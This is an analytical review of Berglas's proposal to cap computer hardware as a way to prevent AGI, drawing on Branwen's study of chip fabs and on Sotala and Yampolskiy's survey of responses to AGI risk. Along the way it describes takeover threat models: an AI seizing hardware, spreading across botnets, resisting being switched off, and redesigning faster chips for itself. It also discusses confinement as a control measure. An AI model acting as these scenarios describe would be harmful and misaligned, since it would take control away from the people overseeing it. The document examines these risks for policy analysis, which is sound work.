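# Restricting Computer Hardware to Prevent AGI: Berglas's Proposal and Later Limits on Computing Power

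## Berglas's proposal to ban faster computer chips

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines an AGI as a system that would perform at or above the human level in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Much of the worry about AGI begins with one of those domains, computer programming. A machine that programmed as well as its makers could presumably write a better version of itself, which could write a better one still, and machine intelligence might then rise very fast. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion or, following the author Vernor Vinge, the Singularity.

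In 2008 the software engineer Anthony Berglas wrote an essay, *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, which proposed preventing AGI by keeping computers too weak to run it. He last revised the essay in January 2012, as "draft 9". He has since changed his mind, and a book, *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* (2015), has replaced the essay. The essay is still one of the earliest arguments for a hardware restriction, a legal limit on the power of the computers that people may make or own.

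### From self-improving programs to a law about chips

Berglas argues that unless intelligence is supernatural, it comes from electrochemical processes in the brain, so a machine could have it too, either by simulating the brain or by working quite differently. A machine about as intelligent as its designers could then understand and improve a copy of itself. The first gains would be small, because the machine would be barely able to make improvements, but each gain would make the next one easier. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction and contrasts it with aeroplanes, which do not design new aeroplanes.

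Berglas uses natural selection to explain why such a machine might harm people. People love their children and help their neighbours because ancestors who did so left more descendants. A program needs neither children nor a tribe. If it gets hold of more hardware, it can run more of itself there, replacing whatever was running before. Among many AIs, the ones that are good at surviving will remain, and it takes only one that is both able and inclined to seize power to cause harm.

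This argument from natural selection is weaker than it sounds. An AI "good at world domination" would dominate the world by definition, but that doesn't show that anyone will build one. Selection also needs a population that varies and reproduces over many generations, whereas Berglas expects a single program to end up with all the hardware rather quickly. He makes a better argument almost in passing, that control over one's surroundings helps with nearly any goal. An AI built to study the universe, or even to prolong human life, must continue to exist and have resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the same reasoning from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and it does not depend on evolution. Berglas adds that people will want AIs for beating rival politicians, companies and nations anyway, so the competitive aims may come from the owners.

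Berglas also does not think anyone could rely on switching the machine off. It might belong to another company or government, or it might have spread across a botnet (a network of other people's computers that an intruder controls). Even if one careful team kept its AI locked in a room, a less careful team would soon build another.

So prevention has to come earlier, and Berglas thinks the law should act on chips. He thinks it hopeless to forbid the software, because once the field is close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step. Chips are easier to control because making them takes large investments, very precise machinery and big teams whose specialities run from ultra-pure silicon to complex logic design. (Gwern Branwen, who cites Berglas in *Slowing Moore's Law*, later looked at how few factories make them.) Restricting chips is the best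 idea in the essay, but it works only if an AGI cannot run on weak ones.

### The comparison with nuclear fuel

Berglas cites the control of bomb-making materials as a precedent. He writes that anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can make an atomic bomb fairly easily, but that making the fuel is much harder and governments control it tightly, though imperfectly. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, a later forum post that argues for a similar ban, adds that clever high-school students can do the physics for a simple bomb, but that producing the uranium and plutonium in the Second World War took an industry about as large as car manufacturing was then.

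Advanced chips and nuclear material are alike as far as production goes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civil and military uses, need a great deal of capital, can be counted by inspectors, and come from a concentrated supply chain. The comparison also helps answer an objection recorded by Sotala and Yampolskiy, that AGI research needs far less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon and so is much harder to detect. That is true of a few people writing software, but Berglas would send inspectors to the plants that make advanced processors, which are much harder to hide.

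The comparison between chips and nuclear material fails once the chips have left the plant. Border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chips give off no such signal. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that several critics of the analogy also object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. This objection applies even more strongly to processors in general. Berglas tries to answer it with a thought experiment, asking whether we would welcome a safe and affordable car that ran on plutonium as an answer to high fuel prices. We clearly would not, but nobody was already driving a plutonium car when governments took control of plutonium. Computers were already in everyday use by 2008, which makes restricting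 them much harder than if people had never had them.

Another difference weakens the argument more. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which better design can reduce only within physical limits, but nobody knows of a similar minimum of hardware for intelligence. Better methods may achieve the same ability with less hardware, so a limit that is safe at first may be useless a decade later.

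Berglas also says little about the politics, beyond remarking that controls on nuclear material could be stronger "if the political will existed". Hatz describes a discouraging precedent, the Baruch Plan, which would have handed fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Hatz also argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful without a close match, because it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Berglas had a similar hope that action might become possible if people came to fear computers as they fear nuclear bombs.

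### A moratorium, and a return to 1990

The proposal has a mild form and a severe form. The mild form is a moratorium that would make it illegal to build faster chips, to deprive any AI of computing power. Berglas saw that this might not be enough, because existing computers might already be able to support an AGI, especially if someone combined them into a supercomputer or a botnet. In the severe form, which he considered ideal, manufacturers would make new processors weaker than the old ones, and society would destroy the old ones. He did not explain who would collect them or what would happen if a country refused.

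Berglas's example of a suitably weak computer has a 10-megahertz processor, which runs through ten million clock cycles a second, and one megabyte of memory. He calls this a thousand times weaker than the computers of his day, which roughly matches the figures he gives elsewhere. He says an ordinary personal computer had two billion bytes of fast memory, or 2,000 times as much, and performed several billion operations a second.

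A desktop computer in 1990 ran at about 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory, and Berglas remembers those machines as perfectly functional. He thinks they would still run virtually all of the most useful applications, except possibly games with high-definition graphics. In his view, computers reached a plateau in the 1980s, by which time word processors, spreadsheets and databases all existed. Hardware has since become much faster, but much slower software has offset the gains. A cap would at least force programmers to write leaner code.

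Berglas had an unusually low opinion of the benefits of computers. In a half-joking companion essay, *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* (2008), he compares the cost of running the Australian tax office before and after automation. It was 1.33% of GDP in 1955, when clerks did everything by hand, and 1.23% in 2007. He argues that the gains from automation went into more complex tax law, which grew from 1,324 pages to 15,698 over the same period. He had also worked on a government portal for permits and fees that failed at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, and he considers the failure lucky for the public. In the main essay, he summarizes the companion piece as finding that "we do not really need computers at all". Someone who believes that would probably see limiting computers to 1990 levels as a small sacrifice.

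But a thousandfold cut would have badly harmed uses of computers outside offices, such as weather forecasting, medical imaging and speech recognition. Berglas relies on speech recognition for his estimate of what an AGI needs.

### How many computers make a brain?

Berglas thinks it very difficult to compare brains and computers directly. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, which fire only about 200 times a second but all work at once. A conventional processor is more than a million times faster and handles only a few dozen bytes at a time. He therefore looks for a task that both can do, and settles on understanding speech, which desktop computers could by then manage with "almost human competence". In people the work falls to the auditory cortex, Wernicke's area and Broca's area. Berglas reckons that it takes up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. If one desktop does the work of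 one ten-thousandth of a brain, then a whole brain corresponds to

1 ÷ 0.0001 = 10,000 desktops.

Since the true share is "well over" 0.01%, this is a ceiling. At 0.1%, a thousand desktops would do.

Berglas does not go on to apply the estimate to his restricted machine, but the step is easy. Each restricted machine has a thousandth of the power of a desktop, so matching one brain would take

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million restricted machines.

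That margin would seriously hinder an AI that relied on hijacking computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that the largest botnets contain between a few thousand and 350,000 computers. On Berglas's figures, 350,000 ordinary desktops would amount to 35 brains, and the same number of restricted machines to about a thirtieth of one. The restriction would hinder a government less, if at all, because an industrial country could probably make and connect ten million simple processors, and Berglas proposes no limit on how many one owner may have.

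This argument rests on three large assumptions. Berglas measures computation by brain volume, as if every part of the brain did equal work for its size. He assumes that the program and the brain regions do the same job, although he admits that the match is "far from perfect", and people generally understand much more of a sentence they hear than a speech program did in 2008. He also assumes that the rest of thinking is no harder to program than speech, relative to the share of the brain it occupies.

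The calculation also leaves out communication between the machines. Ten million computers are not equivalent to one computer that is ten million times as powerful. With a megabyte each, they would have to split any large program into pieces and pass messages constantly, and they would spend much of their time waiting. Leaving this out makes the restriction look weaker than it is, since either more than ten million machines would be needed or the resulting mind would be slow. But slowness does not guarantee that the restriction would work. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before the hardware matched the brain, though he allowed for the "far-fetched possibility" of a slow artificial mind that ran on less powerful hardware.

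Other estimates of the brain's capacity lead to very different numbers. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote estimates of 10^14 operations a second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10^17 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The table compares these with Berglas's estimate, taking his "several billion" operations a second for a desktop to mean three billion.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Desktops of 2008 | Restricted machines |
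|---|---|---|---|
| Berglas, from speech | 3 × 10^13 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Moravec | 10^14 | about 33,000 | about 33 million |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | about 33 million | about 33 billion |

Berglas's estimate is close to Moravec's, but his own description of the brain suggests a figure closer to Bostrom's. With 100 billion neurons, each with 7,000 connections and firing 200 times a second, the brain would pass at most 1.4 × 10^17 signals every second. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, as large as the whole reduction Berglas wanted to impose, so nobody could have said with confidence which side of the line the 1990 desktop would fall on.

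### What Berglas concedes

Berglas concedes that the speed of hardware rarely limits AI research, because "we simply do not know how to write the software". If that was so, a moratorium on faster chips would not have slowed researchers in 2008. They would have kept looking for the right program with the computers they had, and once they found it, ten thousand desktops would have been easy enough to obtain. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the world's fastest supercomputer reached 10^16 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) in November 2012. That equals a hundred human brains by Moravec's estimate and a tenth of one by Bostrom's, though Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the units do not convert reliably.

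The moratorium might still have been useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving while the software lags, so that when somebody writes an AGI there is enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies. Freezing chips at their 2008 level would have stopped the overhang from growing. But if Berglas's premises are right, preventing an AGI from running at all would require the severe measure, and he never shows how any government could be persuaded to adopt it.

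His genome calculation makes matters worse. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs and would fit on an audio compact disc, so he takes it as about 700 megabytes. About 1.5% of it encodes genes. He guesses that 10% of the gene-encoding part has to do with intelligence, and that about 1% of that part differs between people and chimpanzees. Hence

700 × 10% × 1.5% × 1% ≈ 0.01 megabytes,

or some ten kilobytes of data between a chimpanzee's intelligence and ours. Berglas concludes that a few clever insights might solve the problem of AI quite suddenly, and that going from human to superhuman intelligence might not be much harder than reaching the human level.

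The figure is very rough, because the 10% is a guess and the sum leaves out DNA outside genes, where by Berglas's own account people and chimpanzees differ by about 5%. Counting that DNA in the same way would add more than three megabytes, but three megabytes is still a small program, so his conclusion about size holds. The calculation is very weak evidence about the hardware an AGI would need while running, because a small program may still need a large computer. A genome holds instructions for growing a brain, but the resulting brain has hundreds of trillions of connections and takes years to learn anything much.

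The calculation does show that a limit of one megabyte offers little reassurance. Without the last factor, it gives 1.05 megabytes for all the genes that Berglas connects with intelligence, almost exactly the memory of the machine he considers safe. A more recent forum post with a similar plan, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, judges a limit of 64 kilobytes of total storage definitely low enough to prevent an AGI that could gain independence, and two megabytes very likely low enough. Its author calls these figures back-of-the-envelope and admits that nobody knows precisely where the limit for AGI lies.

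How well a ban on faster chips would work depends largely on what sort of program an AGI turns out to be. Berglas expected a mixture of logic, Bayesian networks, decision trees and some neural networks. He admired SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s that could discuss and rearrange a world of toy blocks, and that ran on a computer far less powerful than a basic mobile phone. If AGI were a more intelligent program of that kind, a 1990 desktop might be powerful enough to run it. He thought neural networks were probably of limited use for higher reasoning, because what they learn is an unintelligible array of numbers. They have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, and because they need enormous amounts of computing power, his restriction would have affected them more than the other methods.

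### Buying time

Berglas calls the restriction crude and says that it "might delay annihilation by a few decades or centuries". He offers no calculation, but Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, allows a rough estimate. If computers double in power every two years, a thousandfold cut undoes ten doublings, or about 20 years of progress. A delay of a few decades is therefore believable even if the ban eventually collapses and the industry starts again from 1990-level chips. A delay of centuries would require every government to keep enforcing the ban while programmers remained free to find ways of doing more with less computing power. Later writers on the control of computing power have made similarly modest claims. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that such measures may affect when a capability arrives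 and who gets it, rather than whether it arrives.

One possible use for the time would be to build the "Friendly" AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed, which would be programmed not to harm people. If the first AGI were friendly, its head start in improving itself might let it prevent unfriendly ones from ever developing. Berglas thought this "probably just wishful thinking". He argued that an AI would gain nothing by being friendly, that the force of evolution was too strong, and that we would not understand what such a mind was thinking. He dismissed Stuart Armstrong's idea of a chain of AIs, each controlling a slightly cleverer one, on similar grounds.

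The appeal to evolution does not really answer Yudkowsky, because he plans for the first AGI to leave no competitors, and selection cannot operate without them. The worry that nobody could understand or check such a mind is a stronger objection. Berglas still considers the two approaches compatible, writing that limiting hardware need not stop research into Friendly AI and "just gives us more time".

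If Berglas is right that friendly AI is a fantasy, the ban would only delay the end of humanity. He seems to have thought the delay worthwhile anyway. He responds to those who would welcome machines as the next stage of evolution by saying that he has two little daughters, and that AI means their death.

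## Branwen's study of whether chip factories could be regulated

Berglas thought governments could control chip production, but he wrote only a few sentences about the industry. Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher, examined it in much more detail in his 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, which he wrote before he came across Berglas's proposal.

Branwen argues that some routes to AI need far more computing power than anyone had in 2012, and that cheaper computing depends on new chip factories. These factories are few, very expensive and hard to hide, so states could regulate them and slow hardware progress.

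### Moore's law and the factories behind it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the cost of making a transistor (the tiny switch that does a chip's work) was falling exponentially. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), this version of Moore's law accompanies the doubling of transistor numbers because a chip costs about the same to make however many components it has. Fitting twice as many transistors on a chip therefore halves the cost of each one. The trend lasts only as long as companies can profitably improve their manufacturing, since physics does not guarantee it.

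A chip factory, or fab, takes several years to build and needs air with a thousandth as many particles as the air in a hospital operating room. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). This number used to be the width of the smallest feature on the chip. It is now only a marketing label, but a smaller number still means a newer generation.

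Many well-known chip companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, design chips but own no factories. They pay a manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make the chips. Branwen compares the industry to a bow tie, with many skills and suppliers on one side, many products on the other, and a few factories in the knot. In 2012 fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, so a regulator would naturally start with them.

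Branwen argues that nobody had seriously tried to stop Moore's law, so the fact that it had held for more than 60 years does not show that it is unstoppable. Governments had subsidised chip research throughout, and there had been no major war in the countries that mattered. He thinks even a dramatic technology can decline if rulers want it to, and cites the end of Ming China's great sea voyages and the suppression of firearms in Tokugawa Japan. But in both cases one government acted within its own territory, whereas a limit on chips would need rival governments to agree.

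### Brain emulation or AGI first

Berglas wanted to keep any machine from reaching human intelligence, but Branwen is mainly interested in which kind gets there first. It could be a whole brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a human brain closely enough to reproduce its thinking, or an AGI written from scratch.

People generally expect brain emulation to be fairly straightforward engineering that needs an enormous amount of hardware. The estimates Branwen cites run from 10^18 FLOP/s, for a model of populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for a simulation that follows individual molecules. AGI written from scratch might need as much, or far less if programmers find efficient methods that did not evolve. Slower progress in hardware would make AGI written from scratch more likely to come first, while slower progress in software would make emulation more likely to come first, and slowing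 both might just delay both.

Some people would welcome a restriction that delayed emulation and left AGI ahead, because they consider emulated minds untrustworthy and dangerous, although Branwen notes that others disagree. Berglas would have had little reason to welcome it, since he most feared AGI written from scratch, and the restriction would have done little to protect his daughters from that.

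The length of the delay depends heavily on which estimate is right. In the projections Branwen uses, supercomputers reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019 and 10^43 in 2111, doubling in speed about every 1.1 years. If regulation had halved this pace from 2012 onwards, it would have delayed the first date by seven years, to 2026, and the second by about a century. These figures probably overstate the effect of regulating factories, because supercomputers also become more powerful when their owners buy more chips.

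The contrast between brain emulation that needs a lot of hardware and AGI that needs little has weakened, since today's neural networks need a lot of hardware but don't emulate a brain. Branwen did allow for mixtures of the two, such as a vast neural network based partly on brain scans. If AGI also needs that much hardware, slower chips would delay both emulation and AGI, which is closer to what Berglas wanted.

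Branwen does not recommend the policy. It would probably keep the price of processing power artificially high, which would hurt cheap embedded processors and buyers in poor countries. Many businesses also relied on Moore's law continuing for another decade or more. Slower economic growth causes deaths, and nobody can observe the effects of AGI or emulation in advance to weigh against them. Justifying the policy would take a very solid argument, which he calls "a case I cannot make nor will make here". He assumes somebody has made it and asks whether the policy would work.

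### What a factory costs

Branwen gives the cost of a factory as $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. Between 1998 and 2010 the cost rose by a factor of 3.33, which is 1.74 doublings, so it doubled every

12 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 6.9 years.

After adjustment for inflation, costs double about every 9.7 years. This is much slower than the three or four years given by "Moore's second law", also known as Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock. The table projects costs from the 1998 figure at each rate, in billions of dollars. The last row gives a cost for TSMC's planned "1nm" generation that Branwen added to the essay later.

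| Year | Cost Branwen gives | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 4 years | Doubling every 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2004 | 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 2007 | 3 | 12 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 5 | 24 | 12 | 5 |
| 2028 | over 32 | 1,536 | 272 | 30 |

The slower trend comes very close to the 2028 figure. Some of that is luck, because factories differ in size and the estimates are rough. Branwen quotes both $2 billion and $3 billion for 2004, and one TSMC factory planned for 2015 was projected to cost more than $26 billion. Even so, his suggestion that a leading factory might cost $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s looks too early. If the cost doubled every 6.9 years, it would reach $100 billion around 2040, even without adjusting for inflation.

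The argument holds even if costs rise more slowly than Moore's second law predicts, because very few companies can afford even a $5 billion factory. Intel estimated that a company needed about $9 billion in annual revenue to keep building them, which left five companies. Branwen also cites figures showing that the number of manufacturers fell from 20 at the 130 nm generation to 5 at 22/20 nm. He puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars, roughly the price of that one TSMC factory.

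Branwen thinks regulation would not scatter the industry into smaller plants, because economies of scale are too strong. Manufacturers generally make a product better and more cheaply as they produce more of it. He cites engineers building an early computer at Princeton in the 1940s, who found that ordinary mass-produced vacuum tubes often failed less than expensive ones sold for their long life. If small plants did replace the big ones, their chips would cost more and improve more slowly, which is what the regulator wanted.

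Secret factories are also unlikely. One plant used 55–65 megawatts of electricity, and a plant can contain 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water. Intel expected its Fab 42 to take 10.5 million working hours to build. Methamphetamine, by contrast, can be made in a bathroom. Counterfeit electronics, another of Branwen's examples, are more worrying for a regulator because they usually come from legitimate factories that run extra shifts or divert part of their output. A licensed chip factory could cheat in the same way, so inspectors would have to check its output as well as its location.

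Branwen also uses hard drives to examine whether the industry would catch up after a pause. Their price per unit of storage had been halving about once a year when floods in Thailand stopped much of the world's production in 2011. One early reader of the essay saw no reason why prices in 2013 should be above the old trend. Branwen expected prices to fall at the usual rate from their new, higher level, without catching up, and predicted 79 gigabytes per dollar by August 2014. The actual figure was 33. A temporary interruption can apparently do lasting damage to a trend, though the floods may not be the only cause. The hard drive industry had also merged into three manufacturers, which weakened competition, and the technology may have been getting harder to improve.

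### Concentration since 2012

Branwen predicted that chip manufacturing would keep concentrating for as long as possible, and so far it has. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) lists three companies with 2 nm-generation manufacturing processes: TSMC, Intel and Samsung. TSMC had about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

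TSMC is also increasing its lead in contract manufacturing as a whole, which includes older kinds of chip but excludes chips that companies make for themselves. Its share was 62% in the second quarter of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*. Two years later it was 72.5%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), while Samsung's had fallen from 11.5% to 5.9%. TSMC's lead in the newest generation is less secure, because Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market before TSMC.

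The supply of lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, is even more concentrated than the factories. Branwen noted the machines' high price in 2012, but his argument was about factories. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and Sirois (2026), in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*, describes the Dutch company ASML as having a monopoly on them. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 the year before, so a regulator today could track every new one with a fairly short list. Any limit on ASML's output would quickly affect chip makers, because the company expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, as Euronews reported in *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

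Moore's law has weakened without any regulation. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review dates the change to around 2012, when the cost per transistor began to level off. AI companies still got more computing power by using specialised processors and connecting large numbers of them. One Nvidia system puts 72 processors in a single rack and gives off 120 kilowatts of heat. Berglas set no limit on how many chips one owner could have, an omission that would matter even more today.

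### Would governments agree?

When Branwen posted the essay on an online forum, the most serious objections were about politics. One reader compared the plan with efforts to cut carbon emissions, arguing that if some countries banned better chips, others would see a chance to get ahead by making or using them, and smugglers would supply everyone else. The reader thought the main manufacturing countries would never agree to a ban, and that even if they did, China could carry on alone.

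Branwen replied that stopping Moore's law would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that efforts to stop that spread have gone much better than most people expected. A country that builds a simple atomic bomb is repeating what others did in 1945, but to continue Moore's law it would have to keep improving on the best chips ever made. He imagined North Korea having to double the power of its bombs every 18 months. He also asked how many decades China would need to catch up if no foreign company would sell it the specialised equipment and materials.

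The reader had claimed only that the plan was politically harder than nuclear control, not that it was technically harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty put no controls on the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, and they had an interest in stopping other countries from getting them. Many of the countries best able to build their own bombs were already protected by American ones through NATO. A ban on better chips would require the leading producers to restrain themselves, and would also hurt any country that merely wanted to buy faster computers. Branwen answered that a country gains less from making chips than from having bombs, because it sells the chips and most of the benefit goes to the buyers.

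The reader's argument is stronger than Branwen's. Branwen gives good reasons to think that one country would struggle to continue Moore's law if all the others opposed it, but the others would have to agree first. The buyers he mentions would also make agreement harder, since every country has them.

Branwen himself considers Chinese cooperation a remote possibility, because the government depends on economic growth, distrusts international agreements and feels entitled to develop as the West did. Big chip companies could also defend their interests. He cites a Chinese processor designer who expected to catch up with Intel in about 2031, after which the leading factories might no longer all be in the United States and allied countries. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC now ranks third in contract chip manufacturing, with 5.4% of the market, although TrendForce attributes its recent growth largely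 to parts for PCs and notebooks and to supporting chips for AI servers.

Another reader doubted that high prices would hold the industry back, because customers in rich countries could pay ten times as much. Branwen thought such a rise would be catastrophic for data centres, and noted that the most expensive Intel processor he could find cost $1,050. AI companies have since proved willing to pay far more than that. TrendForce reports that orders for AI processors have filled TSMC's 3 nm and 5/4 nm production lines, and that the company took in nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Because the industry has become concentrated, as Branwen predicted, a ban would need the consent of only a few governments, but Taiwan's government would now have much more to lose by agreeing than it did in 2012.

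## The 2014 survey's rejection and Berglas's change of mind

Like the forum reader who doubted that governments would ever agree to Branwen's plan, Sotala and Yampolskiy were skeptical of restricting hardware. In their survey of ways to deal with AGI, they rejected it along with every other proposal to give the technology up. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies AI risk, and Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. When they first released the survey, as an 82-page technical report in July 2013, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of the field and said that he had written the vast majority of it. The journal version appeared online in December 2014.

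The 2014 survey sorts the proposals by where the safeguard would be. Some concern the AGI's own design and goals, others would confine it from outside, and the "societal" ones concern what governments or people in general should do. The societal proposals range from doing nothing to relinquishment, which means giving up a technology, or the research that leads to it, because of its dangers. Hardware restriction is classed as relinquishment, along with outright bans on AGI.

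### Earlier calls to give up the technology

Relinquishment may be the oldest response to the danger of intelligent machines. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" on machines, because he believed they would otherwise destroy humanity. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested in a much-discussed article that people might have to give up at least some research into AGI, nanotechnology and genetics. Berglas called the article "rambly and rather egotistical" in his bibliography. His own proposal was to limit the machines people could buy rather than what they studied.

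Most writers reject giving up whole fields. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supports only "fine-grained relinquishment", which bans some dangerous aspects of a technology but lets general work on it continue. A ban on faster chips is hard to classify as narrow or broad, because it leaves AI research alone but affects everyone who uses a computer.

Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues consider outlawing AGI itself, either permanently or until society finds a way to settle conflicts between human and machine values. The writer Bill McKibben, who was mainly worried about genetic engineering, lists technologies that societies have given up. He cites Branwen's two historical examples, Chinese seafaring and Japanese firearms, and adds the pesticide DDT, the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs, and genetically modified crops in Western countries. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that Japan fought in the Second World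 War, that China now has a navy, and that American farmers grow modified crops widely. Unlike DDT and CFCs, AGI probably has no reasonable alternative.

The point about alternatives is the best of these replies, and it is also a problem for a chip ban, since a government could buy more of the slow processors. The replies about Japan and China are weaker, at least against Berglas. Japan kept guns scarce for about two centuries before it rearmed, and he would have welcomed a delay that long.

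The survey gives hardware restriction itself three sentences and a footnote. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that Berglas suggests stopping AGI research as well as outlawing more powerful hardware, but his essay doesn't support the claim about research. Berglas compared preventing people from building intelligent computers to stopping the spread of knowledge, and he expected research on Friendly AI to continue under his ban. The mistake matters because most of the survey's objections are about research. The survey summarizes Branwen's argument accurately but leaves out that he declined to recommend the policy.

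### Giving up AGI "for good"

Sotala and Yampolskiy dismiss all of these proposals in one short paragraph. They think relinquishment has many of the same problems as regulation, only worse. They know of no general, multi-use technology like AGI that anyone has successfully given up "for good", and they see no theoretical reason to expect that to change. They conclude that relinquishment is not "a viable class of proposals".

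The historical claim is fair, and it applies quite strongly to Berglas's proposal, since few technologies have more uses than computers. But Berglas never aimed for a ban that would last "for good." He hoped to delay AGI by a few decades or centuries, so a ban that collapsed after forty years would have roughly met his goal. Weng and colleagues' temporary ban doesn't need to be permanent either.

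Sotala and Yampolskiy view other ways of buying time more favourably. They list AGI confinement, which means running the system with limited access to the outside world, among the most promising medium-term measures. They report a consensus that such constraints might buy time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones, yet they still value confinement as a first line of defence. One could argue that a chip ban deserves the same tolerance, although confinement is far cheaper and a laboratory can confine its own AGI without any government's permission.

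There are also some theoretical reasons to think a hardware restriction could work. One is Branwen's argument about factories, which explains how a few governments could enforce a limit, though not why they would want to. Another follows from points in the survey. Sotala and Yampolskiy name the pace of hardware development as one of two main influences on how fast AGI would gain power, and they say that AGIs are easier to control when people have more time to react. One danger they describe is a "speed explosion", in which an AGI that thinks at human speed designs a faster computer, moves onto it, designs the next one in less time, and continues until it reaches physical limits. Each round requires people or an automated plant to manufacture the new hardware, so an enforced ban on faster chips would stop the cycle at the first step, even if the ban had failed to prevent the first AGI.

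The ban would do much less against the other routes they describe. An AGI might improve its own software, or somebody might discover how to run AGIs on far less hardware. An AGI with some money could also briefly use many more machines than it could afford to own, because companies such as Amazon and Google already rented out large amounts of computing power by the hour.

### The objections to regulation, applied to chips

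Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict on hardware restriction refers back to the problems of regulation, so much of their case against it depends on objections they discuss under that heading. They discuss these mainly as objections to controlling AGI research, and a limit on chips avoids some of them.

One problem is that nobody can say what the law should forbid. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt point out that there is no clear division between AGI and narrow AI, which handles only particular kinds of task, and attempts to draw one have failed. A chip ban doesn't need the distinction, because an inspector can measure a processor's speed without judging what counts as intelligence. Nobody knew where to set the limit, but even a badly chosen one can be enforced, whereas lawyers could argue in court for years over whether a program counts as general.

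Secrecy is a more serious problem for controls on research. The economist James Miller thinks AGI programmes would be so easy to hide that most countries would break a treaty against them, even though every country would be better off if they all complied. Sotala and Yampolskiy are less sure, because cutting-edge research tends to need large investments that even modest surveillance might detect. Secrecy is much less of a problem for a moratorium on faster chips, because chip factories are so hard to hide. But under the severe form of Berglas's plan, officials would have to find existing computers before destroying them, including the old laptops in people's cupboards. That would take the kind of large-scale surveillance that Sotala and Yampolskiy consider ethically problematic and politically unlikely.

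Both forms need global agreement. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that one country's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and they cite nuclear disarmament and climate change to show how hard such cooperation has been. They add that limits on research might encourage some countries to work faster, because the first to develop AGI could gain an immense military and economic advantage. A chip ban needs the consent of fewer countries, but each has a stronger reason to refuse, because it can sell faster chips at once, whereas secret AGI research may never produce a working machine.

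Carl Shulman, who has written on arms control for AGI, is more hopeful about agreement. He argues that the prospect of AGI could be so destabilizing that leaders would cooperate more than usual, and that machine intelligences could serve as treaty inspectors, seeing a country's secrets but reporting only violations. Such inspectors might help a later treaty on AGI, but they are of little use to Berglas, who wanted to stop hardware progress before such machines existed.

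Regulation also works badly when those subject to it think it is pointless. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that AGI developers who considered the fears overblown might follow only the letter of the law, so supporters of regulation would have to persuade developers as well as governments. Supporters of a chip ban would have to persuade many more people, including chip engineers and anyone hoping to buy a faster computer. They could hardly have appealed to expert opinion, because mainstream academics did not then regard AGI as a serious threat.

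Goertzel and Pitt suggest that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, as the Soviet satellite did for space flight. By then human-level AGI might be close, and negotiating a new arms control treaty could take longer than building it. Waiting especially weakens a hardware restriction, because every year adds powerful computers that a moratorium on new chips would leave in place. This seems a stronger argument against Berglas than the lack of a precedent, because his plan depended on governments accepting a large and certain loss while the danger still looked remote.

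Despite these difficulties, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support regulation and include it among their most promising medium-term proposals. They note that countries have successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, and they regard an AGI arms race as one of the worst possible scenarios. Miller imagines a country that is losing the race starting a nuclear war to avoid defeat. Sotala and Yampolskiy leave open which kind of regulation would be most effective.

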